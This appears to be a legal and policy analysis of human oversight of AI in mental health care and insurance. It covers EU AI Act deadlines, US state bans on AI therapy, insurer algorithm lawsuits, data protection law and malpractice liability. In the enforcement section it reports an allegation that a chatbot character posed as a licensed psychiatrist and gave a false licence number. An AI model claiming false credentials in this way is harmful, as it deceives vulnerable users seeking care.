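The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The EU postponed these duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their enforcement authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

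| Tool | Likely reason it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Score that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for therapy | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that triages emergency patients by suicide risk | Listed use, and probably a medical device | 2 December 2027, if the listed use governs |
| Commercial score that guides outpatient treatment | Medical device | 2 August 2028 |
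| A hospital's own score, never sold | Uncertain | Depends on its use |

The Omnibus says a tool in both categories should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. Its explanation of the new dates does not address such tools, so a maker of emergency triage software would be unwise to count on the later date.

Medical devices remain on their existing route under the AI Act. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had sought a single procedure under device law. Negotiators gave machinery that treatment but refused it to medical technology. The law firm Taylor Wessing reached the same conclusion in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an update on the May 2026 agreement. The notified body that examines a device will therefore also check whether its design meets Article 14.

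This could still change. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duties even if makers lost some of theirs. Device law requires makers to reduce user errors but has no list like Article 14's of what an overseer must be able to do, so the Commission would struggle to justify removing that article altogether. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the machinery route through a separate revision of device law, which the Omnibus did not adopt.

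A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a suicide-risk score in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 14. Under the original Act, even exempt systems had to comply by August 2030 if they were intended for public authorities. For other buyers, the exemption gives makers a reason not to change old designs, which is a poor incentive when a model needs regular retraining.

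### Fines and binding commitments

A provider that breaches Article 14, or a hospital that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a private hospital group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

Small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is lower, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. A small mid-cap device maker with a turnover of €120 million now faces a maximum fine of €3.6 million, down from €15 million.

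Each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, and how much. Public hospitals provide much of Europe's care, so the headline fines may not apply where many patients are treated. There is a case for sparing these hospitals, because a fine would take money from a service that may already lack the money for enough reviewers. An order to stop using the tool or improve the review would often do more good.

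The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office the power to make a company's commitments binding if the company offers them during an investigation. A company that breaks them faces a fine and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A chatbot company, for example, might commit to passing every suicidal user to a human counsellor, if that would resolve a breach of the Act.

Such a promise would be largely binding, but the user who never reached a counsellor would receive none of the money. The AI Office's power to accept commitments also covers few health tools. The Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems on the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise medical devices and hospitals that use another company's software, and the Omnibus does not give them the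 same power.

### A tool that nobody has time to override

A clinician who has only 18 seconds to review each flag is a hard case for both regimes. Suppose a hospital buys a suicide-risk score that flags 200 patients each morning, and a trained nurse has an hour to review them. She has full authority to reject flags, and the screen shows the main reasons for each flag and a clear button for rejecting it, but she accepts nearly all of them. Only patients whose flags she accepts get a call.

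In the United States, the software would probably satisfy FDA because its maker explains the recommendations and does not intend it for urgent decisions. In FDA's examples of acceptable software, the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time". That expectation is about the product's intended use, not how much time this nurse has that morning. FDA objects when the medical task itself leaves no time for review, as with sepsis, but its guidance does not address a hospital that causes the shortage of time by understaffing.

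FDA would have a stronger case if the maker had advertised that one nurse could clear 200 flags an hour. The advertisement would be evidence that the maker intended users to rely on the software without reviewing the basis for its flags. FDA could then treat the product as an unauthorised device and ask a court to stop its sale, but it could not order the hospital to give the nurse more time.

European regulators could act against both the maker and the hospital, once the duties apply.

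| Regulator | What it could prove | What it could order or seek |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The software hides its basis, or the maker sells it for urgent decisions | Correction, device authorisation, or an end to sales |
| ONC, if its disclosure rule survives | The record software lacks required information about the tool | Correction, or loss of certification |
| European authority, acting against the maker | The design prevents override, or the instructions omit oversight measures | Correction, withdrawal from the market, a fine |
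| European authority, acting against the hospital | The reviewer lacks training, authority or support, or the hospital ignores the instructions | Correction, an end to the use, a fine where national law allows it |

The nurse has the training and the authority, so the European case against the hospital would depend on whether she had enough "support". A staff rota and a count of the flags would prove that she had 18 seconds for each patient. The hospital could reply that no provision sets a minimum time and that most of the flags were straightforward. Either side could win until a court or the Commission interprets "support".

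Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks this difficulty is general, because regulators can check procedures, such as whether a hospital appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch an error. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a test with planted errors can measure that ability. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test, and without a catch rate, regulators have to rely on the paperwork.

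The maker's instructions offer a firmer basis for enforcement. If they specified five minutes of review per flag, 200 flags would take almost 17 hours, and the regulator could use the rota to show that the hospital was not following the instructions, without having to argue about the meaning of "support". However, the Act does not expressly require a minimum review time, and a maker has a commercial reason to leave it out, because buyers could use it to work out how many nurses the product needs.

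## Laws that reserve decisions for a qualified person

A reserved decision is one that the law allows only a qualified person to make. Compliance depends on who made the decision. That is easier to establish than whether a hurried nurse had enough "support" under Article 26 of the AI Act, which a hospital and a regulator could dispute for years. If only a licensed physician may deny a claim and an insurer's software denies one, the insurer has broken the law, even if the software is more accurate than its physicians.

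An organisation accused of a breach can argue that its software did not perform the reserved act, or that a qualified person signed off. State laws on AI therapy mostly raise questions about how the reserved act is defined, while the lawsuits against health insurers depend on whether a signature is enough to show that a qualified person made the decision.

### Illinois's therapy act

On 1 August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect at once. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The act also restricts the professionals themselves, who may not allow AI to:

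- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states.

A therapist's approval makes a difference only for recommendations and treatment plans. She may adopt a software-drafted plan after reviewing it, but she may not let a chatbot comfort a client, even if she reads the transcript carefully afterwards.

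Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it to prepare therapy notes, organise referrals and analyse anonymised data on clients' progress, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. A therapist who records or transcribes a session needs the client's written consent to use AI for any task in this second group. Ticking a box to accept general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

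The act is unclear about suicide-risk tools. Software that monitored a session for signs of suicidal thoughts would probably be detecting a mental state, so a therapist could not use it even as a second opinion. A score like REACH VET's estimates the chance of a future event from past records, and its maker could argue that this is not detecting a mental state. But the act's example of permitted data analysis covers only anonymised data, and staff cannot use a flag without knowing which patient it refers to. The act's examples are not exhaustive, so a court could decide either way.

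The Illinois General Assembly also left physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so psychiatrists seem to escape the four prohibitions that bind psychologists. Read literally, the omission would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. It can investigate a suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000, based partly on the harm done. This makes the rule binding in a way that Carey's testimony was not. However, the penalty goes to the department, and the act does not give the client a right to sue.

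### How other states draw the line

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having banned them by November 2026, but some of these laws are narrower than a ban. Tennessee only forbids companies to advertise or present AI as a qualified mental health professional (Mondaq, *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use Of AI In Mental Health*). Colorado restricts what companies claim and what therapists do, but a company may still make a mental health chatbot available there, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

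The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) gives clinicians less freedom than the Illinois act. A mental health provider, including a psychiatrist, may not use AI in connection with care given directly to a patient, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling and organising notes. The provider's approval can't make any other use lawful. Care includes the prevention of mental illness, so a clinician who phoned a patient because of a risk score might be in breach. She could argue that the software was used to select whom to call and played no part in the care. Nevada also prohibits companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as mental health care if a person provided it. The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude general-purpose chatbots from this ban.

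The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) is unusually exact about human presence. It allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only while the clinician, the software and the client are all interacting in real time, so reviewing the conversation later does not count. A therapist who monitored a chatbot as Sona's counsellors did, phoning users about 11 minutes after an alert, would not meet that standard unless an exemption applied.

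The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) allows companies to offer mental health services only if a mental health professional provides them or they form part of an approved study. A professional may use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, but must review and approve the services. The act's stated purpose is to protect people from psychological harm, "including death by suicide". Maine and Rhode Island also require a licensed professional to deliver therapy, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), though Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027.

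The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, limits advertising and forbids suppliers to sell what users tell them. A supplier can also gain a defence against a charge of practising without a licence by filing a safety policy with the state. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the supplier tests that the chatbot is no riskier than a human therapist, and how the chatbot responds to acute danger. The defence works only if the supplier was following its whole policy at the time of the alleged violation, so a supplier that promised human help in a crisis and failed to provide it would lose the defence.

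| State | In force since | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and court orders to repay users |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies, professional discipline for clinicians |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Action by the attorney general, private lawsuits, professional discipline |
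| Tennessee | July 2026 | Up to $5,000 per violation |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Professional discipline for clinicians, consumer protection law for misleading claims |

Of the four statutes quoted here that restrict clinicians, Vermont's comes closest to giving patients their own remedy, because private parties have the same rights against a company as they do under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

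In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 903, which would have prohibited AI psychotherapy chatbots and limited clinicians' reliance on AI. According to National Law Review, opponents had complained that clinicians would have to keep signing off on routine AI activity, and Newsom thought the bill too broad. He instead signed Assembly Bill 1979, which requires licensed providers to use independent professional judgement when AI informs care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). This requirement resembles Carey's assurance that clinicians are in control, but it places a legal duty on the clinician.

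### Enforcement against chatbots so far

The best-known case relies on none of these statutes. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create and talk to AI characters. A state investigator had talked to one called Emilie. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026) reports allegations that Emilie claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years, offered an assessment and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with the character more than 45,000 times by mid-April.

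Pennsylvania brought the case under its ordinary Medical Practice Act, which bars anyone without a licence from practising medicine or claiming to be a doctor. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* describes it as the first enforcement action to accuse a chatbot of practising medicine unlawfully. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reported that the company's formal response was due by 1 September. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled since then, or whether Illinois or Nevada has penalised anyone under its own law.

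Pennsylvania's case is unusually easy to explain to a judge because it involves a false licence number. It would be harder to make a case over a chatbot that told users it was not a therapist and then gave them therapy. To address this, a bill that the New York Senate passed in May 2026 would prevent operators from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a machine.

### Insurers' decisions to deny care

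Rules that reserve decisions for a qualified person have applied to health insurers for longer, and patients have sued insurers. Insurers often pay only for medically necessary care, and software can quickly compare a request with thousands of earlier ones.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software used in the review must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the software. Georgia similarly requires a licensed provider to review and approve a denial, and Holland & Knight (2026) found that other new state laws also let AI assist an insurer but not be the sole basis for refusing care. Colorado's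 version takes effect in January 2027, according to the Colorado Hospital Association's *Issue Brief 2026 AI in Health Care* (2026).

These rules apply mainly to refusals. An insurer in California may let software approve a claim without human review, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. A comparable rule for suicide prevention would let software add people to a call list but require a clinician to remove anyone.

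State insurance laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating the health plans that large employers fund themselves, or Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare.

Federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024 to decide medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need nursing care, but can't stop paying on the predicted date without first reassessing the patient.

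#### Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is one Cigna accepts for the test or procedure she had. If it is not, the system passes the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Patients sued in California that July in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it was used for low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients had already received the care. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The patients' plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge thought it plausible that Cigna had abused its discretion by interpreting that requirement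 to allow an algorithm to decide.

#### UnitedHealth

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care too early and that they paid for about a year of it themselves. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to override patients' doctors and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only to help plan care, not to make coverage decisions.

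In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaces them. The claims for breach of contract and bad faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise without deciding how Medicare should work.

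Neither judge decided whether the allegations were true, and it is unconfirmed whether either case has since settled or reached judgment. But in both cases, the patients got past the first stage of the lawsuit largely because the insurer had promised a human decision in a document they could sue on.

### Proving that a human decision was nominal

Neither insurer admits that software made the decisions, so the plaintiffs have to show that the people involved did too little to count as the decision-makers.

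| Evidence | Example from the lawsuits | What an insurer can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | An average of 1.2 seconds at Cigna | The claims were simple and nobody needed to open a chart |
| Pressure to agree with the software | UnitedHealth's alleged 1% target | The target guided planning, and doctors remained free to decide on coverage |
| Reversals on appeal | An alleged 90% of appealed nH Predict denials | Patients appeal the worst decisions, so the rest may be sound |
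| The wording of the promise | A "medical director" decides at Cigna | A director who signs a batch has decided every case in it |

Time is the most persuasive of these, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. It is less decisive for the nurse with 200 flags, who has 18 seconds for each, since an expert might decide an obvious case that quickly. Pressure to agree matters even when there is plenty of time, because a reviewer isn't free to disagree if her manager will discipline her for it. A target like the alleged one would therefore undermine what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

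The reversal rate is weaker evidence than it looks because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint. At those rates, if 100,000 patients were denied care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win, but nobody would review the other 99,800 denials. Those might be mostly wrong or mostly right. An independent doctor's review of a random sample of unappealed denials would be much better evidence.

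Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises health companies, warns in *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) that human review may offer little legal protection if it is "nominal, delayed or incapable of changing the recommendation." At a hospital that uses a suicide-risk score, evidence of whether review was meaningful would be access logs for patients' charts, the number of flags per shift and any instruction about how many to accept.

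### Automated decisions in European and British law

European data protection law is more general. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such decisions if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, which need explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

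The word "solely" makes these provisions easy to evade. Wilson and colleagues, who criticize vague claims about humans in the loop, point out that people may have no protection under the provisions once a human takes any part in the decision, and may learn very little about what that human did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision, but the lender didn't know how the score was calculated. If SCHUFA was right, neither company would have had to explain the score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found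 that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The test is how much the result depends on the score, so adding a person at the end changes little if that person nearly always follows the score. This test resembles the one Friedler proposed for M-25-21 and is much harder to avoid than OMB's.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, such as a suicide-risk score. The act allows more automated decisions than before but keeps tight limits on those that use health data. Ministers can set out in regulations what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without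 a new act.

Both systems give the patient remedies that the AI Act lacks. She can complain to the data protection authority, ask a court to intervene and claim compensation for harm. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Where a suicide-risk flag falls

Suppose a European hospital copied REACH VET and phoned each patient when its software first flagged them. The call would depend entirely on the score, which easily satisfies the SCHUFA test. But Article 22 also requires a significant effect, and an offer of help that the patient can refuse probably doesn't have one. Using the same list to decide who could have therapy would have a significant effect, because European regulators' guidance gives access to health services as an example. A clinician who turned away nearly every unflagged patient would be drawing strongly on the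 score. A British hospital would have to show that the clinician's involvement was meaningful, and spending 18 seconds on each case would be poor evidence of that.

The state therapy laws fit these uses differently, because legislators wrote them with conversations in mind.

| What the software does | Illinois | Colorado | EU and UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks patients for a clinician to call | Uncertain | Probably allowed, if the clinician reviews the output | Probably no significant effect |
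| Sends a message that offers emotional support | Prohibited | Prohibited without a clinician present, unless a wellness exemption applies | Probably no significant effect |
| Works through a safety plan with the patient | Probably prohibited | Exempt, if the tool does not diagnose or treat and carries a disclaimer | Depends on what follows from the plan |
| Decides on its own who is refused therapy | Prohibited | Probably prohibited | Prohibited without explicit consent or a basis in law |

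Surprisingly, the Colorado General Assembly exempted safety plans along with breathing exercises, journaling, patient navigation and directories of crisis services. A safety plan is one of the main things a clinician offers after a patient is flagged. These tools are useful and mostly harmless, but a suicidal patient's safety plan could leave out the gun in his house, which a good clinician would have asked about.

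The definitions also miss a decision that software already makes, which is who gets to see a clinician. Vermont defines a therapeutic decision as the "final clinical determination" about diagnosis or treatment, and leaving someone off a list isn't final or, arguably, clinical. Utah's chatbot rules exclude software that only analyses what a person types in order to connect them with a human therapist. That is sensible if the software connects everyone. If there are ten therapists and 100 people waiting, software that chooses which ten people get a therapist has more influence over what happens to the other 90 than any therapist does, and the rules don't cover it.

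### Federal challenges and VA's hospitals

Federal action could also override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI and directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. It is unconfirmed whether the task force has challenged any of the therapy laws.

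The states have a fairly strong defence. Becker's Behavioral Health notes that most of these bans rest on the states' authority to license mental health professionals. States have decided who may practise medicine for well over a century, and a law that prohibits an unlicensed chatbot from giving therapy looks more like an ordinary licensing rule than an AI regulation. Nevada's restrictions on what companies may program are more vulnerable to legal challenge.

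For veterans, a more immediate problem is that state practice laws may not bind VA clinicians. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations without its consent. A VA clinician needs a licence from only one state, which may not be the state where she works, and a 2020 VA regulation lets her carry out her VA duties despite state rules that would unduly interfere with them. The Illinois act would conflict with this arrangement because it recognises only licences issued by Illinois. If it applied in full to VA's hospital in Chicago, a psychologist with only a Texas licence could not give therapy there, with or without AI.

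A state board might still try to discipline a VA clinician who holds its licence, and Vermont's rules on unprofessional conduct cover acts inside or outside the state. But VA would have a good argument that its own policies govern the use of AI in its hospitals, and a state could not easily fine a federal agency. The Illinois act should protect a veteran whom VA refers to a private therapist in Chicago, but a veteran who sees a VA therapist in the same city probably depends on VA and OMB for protection.

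### Whether bans keep people from help

The main objection to these laws is that they take away help from people who have no therapist. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Researchers have yet to show that chatbot treatment is safe and effective for suicidal users, but nobody has shown that a supervised chatbot is worse than no treatment, which is what many people now get.

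The bans may also push people towards less careful products. About half of American adults said in early 2026 that they used AI chatbots, according to National Law Review, and a person in distress in Illinois or Nevada can open a general-purpose one at any hour. The bans cover a company that builds a product for depressed users, tests it with therapists and advertises it honestly, while a company whose chatbot was built for other purposes and which doesn't mention therapy is much more likely to avoid them. New York's rule deals with part of this problem. Lopopolo reports that since November 2025 it has required any companion chatbot, whatever the company calls it, to detect signs of self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service.

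The objection is much weaker when the reserved decision is to refuse or end care or support. Requiring a doctor to decide before an insurer refuses treatment doesn't keep anyone from care, though it may slow refusals and cost the insurer money. The same is true of a rule that only a clinician may drop a patient from a call list or end his therapy. Conversations are the difficult case because the ban itself can remove help.

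States can at least avoid blocking the research that would show who is right. Colorado and Vermont exempt studies that have passed an ethical or privacy review. Illinois's act has no such exemption. Illinois General Assembly records include a bill to add a limited one for clinical research, but its current status is unconfirmed. Without an exemption, a Chicago university comparing a supervised chatbot with a waiting list would risk a penalty for each session.

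Utah is trying to relax human review in stages. In March 2026 it agreed to a one-year pilot in which Legion Health uses a chatbot to authorise refills of psychiatric medicines. Three more pilots followed in October, and Holland & Knight describe the terms for one of them, Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams from photographs of the face. Physicians review every prescription in the first phase. By the last phase they need to check only a sample of at least 10%, random or otherwise. The company can advance only if the software agrees with the physicians 95% of the time and misses none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription.

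This answers the worry about permanent bans better than refusing ever to reduce oversight or taking the company's word, because the company has to earn each reduction. But automation bias will inflate the agreement rate unless the physicians decide before they see the software's answer.

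## Liability, contracts, union agreements and accreditation

When Illinois fines a company for offering AI therapy, the money goes to a state department, not to the harmed client. Older mechanisms let people outside a hospital's management act for themselves. A bereaved family can sue, a hospital can enforce its contract with a software company, nurses can take a broken promise to an arbitrator, and an accrediting body can withhold its approval. These mechanisms differ mainly in what the outsider has to prove.

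### Two malpractice cases

To win a malpractice claim in the United States, a plaintiff must prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and caused harm by doing so. The court asks what that colleague would have done with the same patient and the same AI score.

Suppose a man tells an emergency physician that he has thought about shooting himself. The hospital's software rates his risk as low, so she sends him home without asking whether he owns a gun. He kills himself two days later.

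The software rates a second man's risk as high. The physician talks to him for half an hour, hears nothing alarming, and overrides the score. She sends him home with no follow-up, and he dies within the week.

The first family can show a breach fairly easily, because a competent physician would have asked about the gun whatever the score was. A low score is a poor excuse for not asking, since it is weak evidence about a patient who has just described a method. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about relying too heavily on AI, which could itself amount to negligence.

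The second family has a harder case, because the physician used her judgement and nearly all flagged patients survive. Their best argument is that a follow-up call costs so little. American judges sometimes call a precaution reasonable when its burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

burden < probability of harm × size of harm

In the earlier worked example, a flagged patient had a 1.2% risk of death and calls prevented one in ten deaths, so each call had a 0.12% chance of saving a life. If a court valued a life at $10 million, each call would be worth $12,000. Malpractice courts look mainly at what competent clinicians do, so this calculation supports the family's argument but doesn't decide the case.

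Families can also sue the hospital and the software company.

| Defendant | Wrong low score, which the clinician followed | Correct high score, which the clinician overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She ignored what the patient told her | She had no good reason to dismiss the warning |
| Hospital | It answers for its employees, and it may have bought a score without testing it on its own patients | It answers for its employees, and it may have left them no time to consider warnings |
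| Vendor | The model was defective, or the company overstated its accuracy | Little, unless the software hid its reasons or buried staff in false alarms |

The vendor is often the hardest party to hold liable. American courts disagree about whether software is a "product" under product liability law. A vendor can also argue that it only had to warn the clinician, who then made her own decision. The FDA exempts some software from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations, which also makes it easier for the vendor to blame the clinician.

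### Proving that better care would have prevented the death

The family must usually show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. If calls prevent only one death in ten, the chance that a call would have prevented any particular death is 10%, so each family's claim fails, even if not calling was plainly careless.

Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival. In those states, if a patient lost a hypothetical 10% chance of survival and the family's losses were $2 million, the family could recover $200,000. Dent and colleagues' results for REACH VET are too uncertain to replace the 10% with a real figure.

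A family that blames poor review must also prove that careful review would have changed the decision. If reading the chart carefully would have changed the decision half the time, and the changed decision would have prevented one death in ten, careful review would have had only a 5% chance of saving the patient.

Evidence about the individual can be much stronger than these averages. The first man had described a method, and the physician could have admitted him or arranged for someone to remove the gun. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. Many courts make an exception when the clinician's duty was to prevent the suicide, most readily for patients in hospital.

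### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

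Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a scenario closer to the two suicide cases. Their 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If the AI had detected the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. A jury would therefore probably be less sympathetic to the second physician, who overrode a correct warning, than to the first, although the first arguably took less care.

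Jurors may also want to blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault among the victim, the organisation using the AI, the person operating it and the AI system. A third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, participants often moved that share to the victim and the operator. In a suicide case, this shift could reduce the family's compensation and increase the clinician's share of the blame. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these experiments are better evidence about first reactions than about verdicts.

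Doctors already expect to take the blame. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), which draws on the same interviews as the 2025 paper, takes its title from a physician's description of prescribing with AI advice. Some of the doctors thought documenting their reasoning would protect them, but one worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the advice would affect their own liability.

Fear of being sued could make review worse. A clinician who expects a lawsuit only when she overrides a high score has a reason to accept every high score, and perhaps to hospitalise patients who don't need it. A short written reason for accepting or overriding a score would at least give a court a record to examine.

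### Suing VA

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a veteran's family with a malpractice claim against VA sues the United States rather than the clinician. A judge decides the case without a jury, under the malpractice law of the state where the negligence occurred. Before suing, the family must send VA a written claim within two years. They can go to court if VA rejects the claim or fails to decide within six months.

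The act covers only negligent or otherwise wrongful conduct, so a family can't win just by showing that VA's model was defective. It also excludes independent contractors, so if VA referred the veteran to a private therapist who was negligent, the family would have to sue the therapist.

The largest obstacle for claims about an algorithm is the discretionary function exception, which protects the government's policy choices. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception applies only if the employee had a choice and the choice was of the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political considerations. An employee has no choice if a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific action.

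| What the family challenges | Does the exception protect VA? |
|---|---|
| VA set the REACH VET threshold at 0.1% | Probably, because VA weighed patients' needs against staff time |
| VA employed too few clinicians to make the calls | Probably, because staffing depends on budgets and priorities |
| VA left military sexual trauma out of the first model | Arguable, because VA gave a statistical reason rather than a policy one |
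| Nobody tried to call after a first flag | Probably not, if VHA's rule left staff no choice |
| A clinician misread the chart after a repeat flag | Probably not, because this is ordinary medical judgement |

VHA's rule on first flags is therefore more useful to a family than any official's assurance that clinicians are in control. The family must still show a duty under state law and prove causation, but the rule removes a defence that would otherwise end the case before a judge considered either.

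This also gives VA an incentive to write vague rules, because adopting specific duties means accepting more lawsuits. A rule that "clinicians must attempt contact within a week" exposes the department to claims that it would not face under a rule that "clinicians should provide suitable follow-up."

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, or the family of someone who dies, must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The company can't avoid this liability through its contract with the hospital.

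The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

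Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a family could use a breach of it as evidence that a product was defective. For example, if a company sold a suicide-risk score that clinicians couldn't override, the family could ask the court to presume that the score was defective.

The directive would not cover the situation of the nurse with 18 seconds for each flag, because her hospital bought the software rather than made it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with negligence claims, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned. The family would have to rely on national negligence law.

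Even if the directive had passed, it might not have helped them much, because its preamble excluded cases in which a person made the harmful decision and the AI had only provided information or advice. Like OMB's principal-basis test, it would have offered the least protection where a hospital could point to a human decision-maker.

### Contracts between hospitals and vendors

A hospital can ask for more than the law requires when it buys a risk score. Four kinds of clause matter most for oversight.

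**Audit rights** let the hospital or an independent expert inspect the vendor's test results and changes to the model. Without them, a hospital that suspects the score ranks women inaccurately may have to take the vendor's word, as the Fuller Project in effect had to take VA's.

**Logging duties** require the software to record each score, the reasons it displayed, the model version, who opened the result and what they did next. A family has two years to bring a claim against VA, so a log kept for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could be deleted before the family's lawyer asks for it.

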